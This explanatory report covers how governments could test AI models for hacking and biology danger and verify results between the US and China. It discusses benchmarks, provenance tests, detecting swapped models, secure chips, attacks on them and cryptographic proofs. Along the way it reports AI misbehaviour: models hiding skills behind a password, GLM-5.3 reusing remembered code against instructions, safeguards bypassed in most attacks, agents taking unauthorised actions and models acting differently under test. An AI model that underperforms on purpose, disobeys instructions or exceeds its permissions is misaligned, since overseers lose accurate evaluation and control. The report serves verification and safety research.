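One test of dangerous capabilities run on GLM-5.2 was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it. The model has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can, and earns points for each stage from crashing the program to taking full control. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the points, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview earned 57.2 per cent.

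**Testing again without safeguards.** Removing a published model's refusals can take only minutes, as MacCarthy notes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), but CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place. That probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because the model did not refuse any of the ten exploit tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. The model did refuse some sensitive biology questions, so CAISI regards its misuse results as a lower bound. CAISI's biology test also measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A model that gave long but wrong instructions for making a virus would do badly on this test, even though the instructions would be of little use to a terrorist.

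Removing a model's refusals may not reveal an ability that its developer has deliberately hidden. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skill without it. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. This is a strong reason for the draft pledge to keep allowing further training, though such training may not reveal everything. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

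The testers compare the score with the agreed threshold, allowing for the margin of error, and send the result to the other government. They might publish the score but share the records of individual attacks only in private, because a record of a successful attack shows readers how to repeat it.

CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release. However, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the centre tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week but did not publish the results for months. A pledge should therefore set a deadline for reporting.

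### Two years of official tests

In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek models trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Late that year it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on two sets of hacking tasks and compared it with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Kimi scored 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, against 42.2 for gpt-oss, but only 40.0 on Cybench, against 49.5. If a treaty had used only one of these tests, the choice of test would have determined which model ranked higher.

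To reduce this problem, CAISI now combines many tests with a method that psychologists developed for school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

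CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of completing a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should complete about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of completing. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

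The formula uses a single number to describe a model's ability in every kind of task, and the Kimi results show that this is only roughly accurate. A model with a modest overall score could still be unusually good at the one thing a pledge forbids, so separate scores for hacking and biology would be safer for a danger threshold than a combined one.

### Five laboratories and one model

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. It is the best example so far of what happens when several laboratories test the same weights. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* includes some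 of the figures from both.

The security firm Irregular tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on a series of simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of the model on 30 October, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in November the Israeli company A Security compared the model with six others.

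| Tester | Task | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cyber tests | Best open model so far, about four months behind leading US systems |
| Anthropic | Building working attacks on software flaws | Succeeded in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Completed three at least once |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Writing attack code | More than twice as capable as Z.ai's previous model |
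| A Security | Finding flaws planted in web applications | Found 86% per run, matching or beating the five closed models tested |

Japan's test supports Loke and Casper's claim that any state can check a published model. The results do not strictly contradict one another, because each laboratory asked a different question, but a government could easily cite whichever result suited it. It could cite A Security to argue that Chinese open models are ahead, although that comparison included no Anthropic model. Or it could cite Irregular to argue that they are far behind, since GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, slightly different test.

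### Why honest laboratories get different scores

The choice of tests can matter more than anything else. V4 Pro appeared about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. This difference could arise even if DeepSeek reported every score accurately. CAISI included some tests that nobody outside had seen, and it committed to the full set beforehand so that it could not later pick the ones on which V4 Pro did worst.

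Familiar questions also inflate scores. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code that the model remembered from its training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Sometimes the remembered code only supported what the model had already found. Cutting off the internet does not help, because the memory is in the weights. In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did. A laboratory that marked only the final answers would have overrated the model's ability to discover new flaws.

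Small differences in the set-up also affect scores. CAISI's scores in mathematics were 5 to 10 per cent lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An organisation may not reproduce even its own result exactly. In its report of 8 July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. In a joint note with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) fifteen days later, the score was 24 per cent. Neither document explains the change.

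The remaining differences are due to chance. Suppose a pledge's annex held 41 tasks, as ExploitBench does, and a model had an even chance of completing each of them. The standard error of its score is then √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the total number of attempts:

- With one attempt at each task, the standard error is 7.8 points. Two laboratories that did everything alike could still differ by up to about 22 points in 19 comparisons out of 20.
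- With ten attempts at each, it falls to 2.5 points, and the two scores should usually be within 7 points of each other.

In the example given with the draft pledge, one government measured 40 per cent and the other 60. Chance could explain that gap if the model attempted each task once, but would be very unlikely to if it attempted each task ten times. After ten attempts, the two laboratories would know to look for a difference in their methods.

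### A protocol that both countries could run

The draft pledge already covers the tools, the running time and the number of attempts. A joint protocol would add the fingerprint of the files, the prompts and the scoring rules. It should also require more attempts when a result is too close to the threshold to call, before anyone alleges a breach.

The test tasks are harder to share. If the two governments exchanged them in advance, a developer might obtain them and train its model on the answers. It would be better for each government to write half the tasks in secret and give the other a digital fingerprint of its half before any model arrives. When a model needs testing, they would exchange the tasks, use the fingerprints to check that nobody has changed them, and both run the full set. They would then have to retire those tasks and write new ones, which is expensive, but neither government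 could tailor its tasks to the model being tested.

Governments may be reluctant to reveal even test questions they have already used, since a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen contains knowledge about designing pathogens. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls technical exchanges of this kind "delicate but doable". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he suggests favouring techniques that improve safety far more than capability, and discussing testing in broader terms if the details are too risky to share. He thinks that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now, and that the two countries should each improve their own testing and learn how the other does it.

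Ten governments already share test methods, as Just Security reports, but China is not in their network. If American and Chinese laboratories ran the same harmless test on an old open model and compared every step, they could find many of the differences in their methods before relying on such tests for anything important.

### Whether one model comes from another

Investigators may also need to know where a model came from. The draft pledge exempts lightly retrained versions of older models, and it counts the compute used on an earlier model toward the total for any model derived from it. A company might pass off a new model as a lightly retrained version of an older one, or an anonymous account might publish an altered copy of a forbidden model. *Provenance tests* compare the models themselves, because any alteration to a model changes its digital fingerprint.

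The most reliable of these tests use both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain even after extensive further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University used the fact that a model's internal units can change places without affecting what the model does. Their test measures how closely two models' units match, then shuffles one model's units many times, measuring the match after each shuffle. Unrelated models should match no better in their original order than when shuffled, so if the original order matches far better, the two models almost certainly share an origin.

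Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone who knew about the test could defeat it by shuffling the units before publication, so they built a second version that withstands shuffling and even the retraining of individual layers. The second version worked reliably in their experiments but, unlike the first, has no exact error rate.

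When investigators have the weights of only one of two models, they can compare the models' answers to test whether one was derived from the other. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena did this with more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), checking whether a suspected pair agreed more often than unrelated models do. Their test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it flagged were related. These models had at most four billion parameters, and a pledge would cover far larger ones. A positive result would justify asking a developer for its training records, but not accusing a state of a breach.

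In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in their weights. Huawei denied the claim. The correlation is weak evidence until someone establishes how often unrelated models score as high (the test's false positive rate).

None of these methods reliably detects *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, as American critics accuse Moonshot of doing. The new model can start from its own random weights, so its final weights need not resemble the other model's.

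### How far behind the open models are

Even a good test of the public files comes too late to prevent their publication. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Copies may be running on private machines that nobody monitors.

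The harm this does depends partly on how long defenders have already had to prepare for a model of that ability. Open models have trailed closed ones for years, and in a July 2026 study UK AISI measured the gap in hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that require an expert with ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated computer networks. Each model had ten attempts at the best known of these, The Last Ones, which requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

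| Open model | Tester and subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields combined | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, hacking | About 4 months |

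UK AISI's earlier tests, on models released between January and September 2025, put the lag at 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking appears to have narrowed. The estimates rest on a few models, and UK AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also have no human defenders. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the lag may be slightly shorter than the table suggests.

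In July UK AISI cautioned that its figures were not a forecast of whether open models would repeat the recent leap made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Within about two months Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos at building attacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in pointing out the dangers of open models, but CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag is broadly consistent with Anthropic's finding. Anthropic had used the interval to give selected defenders access to Mythos, and they found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

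This lag gives both governments early warning. When testers find that a closed model has crossed the danger line, the governments can expect an open developer to reach it in perhaps four to seven months. They could use that time to repair software, prepare the tests and identify the companies most likely to reach it first. The next step would be to test those companies' models before publication.

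### Testing before publication

Officials had a brief chance to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be published. The company opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2, but never achieved full control of the target, which the most capable closed models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

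A week was enough for a useful first opinion, but not for a full examination. Because of the way K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their overall rating of its hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. They also could not be sure that Moonshot would publish exactly the model they had tested, though a later test of the public files could check this. Neither institute had the power to delay K3's release if it had proved dangerous. Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

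Z.ai, by contrast, delayed GLM-5.3 voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A few partners got access first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

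The delay was a real change in behaviour, but it did not produce safeguards that would have satisfied a treaty. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attacks. Z.ai had also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, which is difficult to enforce once anyone can retrain the model. Under a pledge, the company would have to agree to let somebody else choose the length of the delay, its partners and the standard for release, all of which it chose itself in this case.

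Developers might object less to testing before publication than to other inspections, because they intend to give the weights away. If the model passes, a foreign tester who has copied it gains only a few weeks' head start. A copy is a bigger problem if the model fails, because the tester would then hold a dangerous model that nobody else is allowed to have. The developer should therefore keep the weights on its own machines, or deposit them with a laboratory that both countries accept, while the other government's experts run the tests. Until the weights are published, the model is in effect closed, which makes it harder to check.

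A government could make its developers consent. China may be better placed to do so than the United States, whose voluntary review exempts open-weight models. Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators already require models to be registered and tested, though at first mainly to control information online. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may control open models at different levels according to their risk. If it does, a rule that the developer must wait for test results would fit naturally at the highest-risk level.

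### What hosting platforms can stop

MacCarthy's plan to bar hosting platforms and cloud companies from offering models that fail their tests relies on American law, which covers Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He rejects the common objection that a ban would be useless because copies spread around the world within minutes. He argues that laws against guns and pirated films don't stop every offender either, but they make the banned items harder to get and less attractive to ordinary people. He expects that a banned model would end up in the parts of the internet where criminals trade stolen credit cards, and that respectable companies would avoid it.

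MacCarthy is probably right about respectable companies, but criminals and hostile governments, the main reason for restricting such a model, would be harder to deter. He also argues that users can strip the safeguards from closed models, for example by further training. But the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who does this, which is impossible once a model has been downloaded.

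Cloud companies may be a better place to enforce a ban than download sites, because few criminals own the 25 or so H100 chips needed to run a model with two trillion parameters. But a cloud company would have to find out what its customers are running. Fingerprints would miss altered copies, so the company would need to run a provenance test on private files, and many innocent customers would object. Smaller or heavily compressed models would need fewer chips and could escape the check.

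The limits of takedown orders are clearest across borders, as MacCarthy acknowledges. China bans Hugging Face, so users there get models elsewhere, including from Alibaba's site ModelScope. Yet 41 per cent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, according to Loke and Casper. An American takedown order could therefore deprive a Chinese developer of much of its foreign audience without affecting its audience at home. Removing a model from the main sites in both countries would require both governments to act, ideally on the same day and based on the same test. Even then, some copies would remain in use. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open models are already widespread in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

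Platforms could help more before a release than after it. An American law could require them to obtain the files of any very large model several weeks before publishing it, and to wait for the test results. A Chinese developer that wanted foreign customers would then have a commercial reason to submit its model, whatever its government had promised.

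## Checking a closed model remotely

A rival government has to check a closed model remotely because the weights stay on the developer's machines. Suppose an American company, under a testing pledge, tells China that its new model scored 40 per cent on the agreed hacking tasks, below the limit of 50, and then puts the model on sale. Chinese officials would want to know what the model can really do, whether the model on sale is the one the company tested, and whether the company is offering a stronger one elsewhere.

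Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Even a faultless test doesn't show what the model on sale can do if the company tested a different one. A company that sells the model it tested may still keep a better one for a favoured client, and to rule that out, it would have to show that no such model exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges of checking AI agreements.

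### Testing through the service

The cheapest approach is to buy access. A foreign laboratory can open an account, send the test tasks through the API and mark the replies. This tests the model as customers get it, with its refusals, filters and usage limits, which is the right thing to measure if the pledge concerns what customers can do with the model. But if testers must remove the safeguards first, as in the draft pledge, a score obtained this way is only a lower bound on what the model can do without them. A score above the limit is strong evidence that the model is too dangerous, but a score below it may only mean that the filters worked.

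The developer also sees every question, so it can train its next model on the tasks or change the model during the test. A tester who wants a better measurement needs more access from the developer, such as a version without filters or permission to train the model further. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that effective tests may require this access, and that testers without it may miss a model's highest level of ability. The Tsinghua University researcher Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

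Friendly governments already get some of this help. Dong cites a British report of 4 August 2026 on controlled hacking tests, in which agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions. Such arrangements are harder between competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They had run a similar exchange in 2025. If a repeat is difficult for two companies in the same city, an American developer is unlikely to switch off its filters for a Chinese laboratory unless the US government orders it to.

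### Comparing the replies

A tester who has examined a model still needs to know whether customers get the same one. Most research on this question concerns commercial fraud, in which a service advertises an expensive model but secretly uses a cheaper one. Under a pledge, the usual worry is that a developer gets a weaker model approved and then serves a stronger one. The same detection methods apply in both cases.

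The obvious checks work badly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Asking a model for its name often fails, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one. Comparing replies word for word also fails. When they sent 100 questions to various commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, the replies never matched exactly, even with randomness switched off, because different machines and software round their calculations differently.

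Software that recognises a model's writing style does better, but only when the models differ a lot. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, it identified the source about 98 per cent of the time for models from different families and about 80 per cent for larger and smaller models in one series. When Cai and colleagues used it to tell a model from a compressed copy of itself, it did no better than chance. That failure could be acceptable under a pledge, because a compressed copy is no more dangerous than the original. Failing to detect a stronger successor from the same series would matter a great deal, and such a successor is also the substitute most likely to write like the approved model.

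### How many queries it takes

A developer can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to an undeclared model. Suppose it sends 1 per cent of requests there, chosen at random, and the tester recognises every reply from that model. The probability that n queries all miss the undeclared model is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. The tester therefore needs 299 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one reply from it.

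If the tester recognises only some of the substituted replies, the number grows. Let q be the share of replies that come from the substitute and d the share of those that the tester recognises. Then

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q × d)

which is close to 3 ÷ (q × d) when the substitution is rare.

| Share of substituted replies recognised | Queries for a 95% chance of catching one, if 1% are substituted |
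|---|---|
| All | 299 |
| Half | 598 |
| One in five | 1,497 |
| One in ten | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the tester never mistakes a genuine reply for a substituted one. If such mistakes happen, a single suspicious reply proves nothing, so a government should not accuse another on that basis, and the tester has to compare totals. If the test flags half of the substituted replies but also 1 per cent of the genuine ones, an honest service produces about 10 flags in 1,000 queries and the cheating service about 15. Telling them apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction takes about 5,500 queries, which is still affordable.

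### A test on real services

*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, gives an idea of how well recognition works in practice. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An auditor who has a copy of the advertised model can therefore calculate how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal expected from the model at that point. Genuine replies should have scores near zero. If their scores followed a normal curve exactly, about one genuine reply in 740 would score above 3.

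Honest services differ in their settings, such as how much randomness they allow, which shifts the scores of all replies together. The auditor first corrects for this by adjusting one setting, the temperature, until the batch's scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

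TokenRhythm tested the method on services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The method wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. The table shows how often audits detected cheating for some of the substitutes tried.

| Advertised model and substitute | 5% replaced, 200 queries | 10% replaced, 200 queries | 10% replaced, 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short replies | 76% | 100% | 100% |
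| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release, short replies | 9% | 33% | 62% |
| The same pair, longer replies | 19% | 69% | 93% |
| The same pair, longer replies, substitute hosted by its developer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a sibling model, longer replies | 95% | 100% | 100% |

An audit of 200 queries cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one chip. The method easily detected a model from another company, but the previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. The result in the fourth row is a serious concern for using such a test in a treaty. The substitute was the same model as in the third row, but the auditors drew its replies from a different host, and the method missed it every time.

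The method also requires the advertised model's weights, which nobody outside the company has when the model is closed. Without the weights, a tester could save many answers during a supervised test and later compare them with answers from the service, but this kind of comparison is weaker. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, one such test performed no better than chance when a compressed copy supplied 20 per cent of the answers. The developer could instead keep the weights on a machine that both sides trust. The machine would score the replies testers submit and return only the scores. This would extend *API-TAIL*'s method to closed models, but it needs the secure hardware described below.

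A dishonest developer may also recognise the tester. It can answer known test questions with the approved model and everything else with the substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and a government would also want many accounts that nobody could link to it. But these calculations all assume that the developer substitutes at random. If it reserves the stronger model for a few chosen customers, nobody else will receive a reply from that model, however many queries they send.

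### Proving a test result without handing over the weights

A developer that wants others to believe its test result could give them much better evidence than samples of text. The procedure has seven steps:

1. **The developer commits to the model.** It puts the weights and a long random number through a public formula that produces a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the other government. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, but the developer cannot later swap in a different model that matches it. This is a *cryptographic commitment*. The developer makes another for the software that runs the model.
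2. **Both sides agree on a test program.** Their experts read its source code and confirm that it will load the model, run the tasks and release only the score. The testers commit to their tasks in the same way.
3. **A secure chip loads the program.** The chip has a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. It takes the program's fingerprint and signs it. After both sides have checked that this is the program they agreed on, the developer sends the key to its encrypted weights and the testers send the key to their encrypted tasks.
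4. **The program checks what it has received.** If the weights or the tasks do not match the commitments, it stops. Otherwise it runs the test.
5. **The chip signs the result.** This signed report is a *remote attestation*. It contains the fingerprints of the program, the model and the tasks, the score, and a new number chosen by the testers so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
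6. **The testers check the signature** against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
7. **The machines that serve customers make similar reports.** Each one gives the fingerprint of the model it is running. If it matches the fingerprint in the test report, that machine is running the tested model.

If everything works, the testers learn the score without seeing the weights, and the developer never sees the tasks. In the example, Chinese officials could confirm that the model on sale was the one that scored 40 per cent, without ever holding a copy. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives a very similar example of what governments might want to check, namely that the model running on certain chips has passed certain tests. Amodo builds tools for such checks, so it benefits if governments want them, but it admits that it needs their guidance on which claims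 to tackle first.

Running a model this way seems to slow it only modestly. Cai and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, using a single H100. With one user, the secure mode reduced output by 15 per cent, from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 requests at once, as in a busy service, it reduced output by less than 3 per cent. The models a pledge would cover need many such chips working together, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the secure mode would slow them. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024, the secure mode on the H100 worked only on one chip at a time. Nvidia has since extended it to groups of linked chips.

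### What Scher and Thiergart conclude

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a test that rival states could trust. It must use the right model, protect both sides' secrets and actually measure the danger. They consider the first two nearly solved in theory for simple tests. They estimated that proving a company had trained, tested and deployed the same model would take one to four more years of work. They are much less hopeful about the third condition. For sufficiently advanced AI, it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out a model's full ability even if the developer or the model is trying to hide it. When MIRI summarised their work in March 2026, it warned that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

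Frequent updates are a more ordinary problem, because any change to the model between the outside test and the release changes the fingerprint. Repeating the full test after every change would be slow and expensive. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cryptographically secured record of changes, which could show that the model on sale was made from the tested one with only a few small changes. The pledge would have to define "small", perhaps with a limit on further training like the one in the draft clause. The developer should also register each compressed version it serves, or those versions will fail the fingerprint check even though the model has hardly changed.

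They also consider cruder substitutes in case the secure hardware is not ready. Testers could repeat the developer's tests through the public service and see whether the scores agree. Inspectors could watch the developer's staff carry out the tests. A government could even steal the model through cyber espionage and test it at home. Stealing the model would give excellent evidence, but a government could hardly use that evidence in public, and the draft pledge would require the victim to report the theft.

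### Trusting the chip and its maker

All seven steps depend on a secret signing key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts that key can sign a report about a test that never took place. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia does not design its secure mode to resist advanced physical attacks, and that current AI chips have not been tested enough in the real world for anyone to be confident in their security.

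Their warning has held up. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the data passing between the memory and the processor in servers with Intel and AMD chips, and in some cases recovered the keys used to sign attestations. They could also use such keys to make an AI program appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it was not. The attack requires physical access to the server. Banks that rent cloud computers can probably accept that risk, because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines. Under a pledge, however, the developer being checked may own the machine, have help from a government's laboratories, and have months to work undisturbed.

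Moving the machine to the tester's country would instead let the tester attack it to steal the weights, which is the argument for a neutral site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, includes data centres that the parties would build and guard together. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar scheme, with simple checking devices in ordinary data centres and one jointly verified centre for the confidential calculations. Such a site would make physical attacks much harder, although developers would still have to send their most valuable files there in encrypted form.

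The chip's maker must also be trusted, because it issues the certificates and could certify a fake chip or leave a back door, perhaps on its government's orders. China has little reason to accept Nvidia's signature on a claim about an American model, and the United States would be as unwilling to accept Huawei's on a Chinese one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board proposes that several countries examine the hardware and software for back doors. A pledge could also require signed reports from both an American chip and a Chinese chip, so that a forger would have to defeat both. The two chips would not produce exactly the same text, but their reports should give the same fingerprint of the weights and, within the margin of error, the same score.

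### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* could replace some of this trust. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and later proves that the committed model produced a given output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. Even a developer with full control of its hardware could not forge the proof.

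Dong is right that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that a computation took place without revealing the weights, but doing this for a full test of a leading model takes too much computation to be practical yet. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues used a system called zkLLM to produce a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. In 2025 Tiancheng Xie and colleagues reported that zkPyTorch needed about 150 seconds for each token from Llama-3. Suppose the agreed test has 41 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the model writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, which is plausible for a long hacking task. At 150 seconds per token, the proofs for all 41 million tokens would take 195 years. Many computers could share the work, but a model with two trillion parameters is 250 times the size of the smallest Llama-3 and would need more computation for each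 token.

Checking a random sample would take less computation. The developer first commits to a complete record of the test, and the testers then choose which parts the developer must prove. If 1 per cent of the tokens are false, checking 299 tokens gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false token, and at 150 seconds each the proofs would take about twelve and a half hours. This check would probably miss cheating that altered only a few decisive tokens, so testers would also need to sample whole attempts.

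Sampling works without zero-knowledge proofs if both sides agree on a machine for repeating the calculation. The developer keeps a log of the requests it has answered, and a checker picks some at random and reruns them with the committed weights. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries the parties want to be able to detect, and hardly at all on the log's length. To detect a 1 per cent share, 299 checks are enough whether the log holds a hundred thousand requests or a billion.

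Since replies rarely match word for word on different machines, the checker needs a looser comparison. TOPLOC, a method published in 2025 by Jack Min Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect, records a compact summary of the model's internal calculations alongside each reply. The summaries take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight gigabytes for a billion tokens. In experiments on models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The checker can repeat the calculation faster than the original run because it already has the whole reply and can process all its tokens at once.

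| Method | What outsiders must trust | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies from the service | That the developer does not treat testers differently | Misses close relatives of the approved model |
| Remote attestation | The chip, its maker and whoever guards the machine | State attackers may extract the signing key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the program that uses it | Far too slow for a full test of a large model |
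| Re-running a sample | The machine that repeats the work, and a complete log | Both sides must accept a place to put the weights |

Re-running a sample of logged requests may be the most practical of these methods for a large service, but it needs trusted computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". It also cannot detect requests that the developer never logged.

### How close the tools are to use

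Experts disagree widely about when these checks will be ready for use between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board divides the possible checks into audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and protection for whistleblowers. It considers the secure mode of recent chips good enough for some confidential tests today, though probably not secure against every state. Experts' estimates for developing hardware checks that would be useful between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board therefore suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic records while the hardware matures.

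The board's brief and the two long technical reports on verification are not fully independent. Scher and Mauricio Baker, first author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, both joined the expert discussion that informed the brief. The three documents' agreement on which methods look promising should therefore count for less than agreement among three separate groups.

Chinese researchers have begun to work on the question too. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve researchers from China and Western countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the US and Chinese governments could verify AI commitments. They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that somebody can check, and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

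The methods for checking a closed model fit these headings fairly well. Supervised tests and audits are forms of oversight, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs provide proof, and secure chips and neutral data centres are infrastructure. Remote attestation needs all three, because people must review the test program, the signature must be sound and the chip must resist tampering. A government that invested only in better chips would still lack a test program that both sides had approved.

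Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop the mechanisms in a way both would trust, since a country may suspect any device its rival designed alone. Dong makes a related complaint that safety tests rely on standards American institutions wrote for the closed models of American companies. Dong would build technical checks now, so that later agreements need less trust, rather than wait until the two countries trust each other.

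The two countries could also try out these tools in a joint test on an old open model, which would help them compare their methods. They could follow the seven steps on both American and Chinese chips and invite each other's specialists to try to forge a report. A successful attack would do no harm, and the organisers would learn how much skill and time it took. The two governments are not known to have run such a trial.

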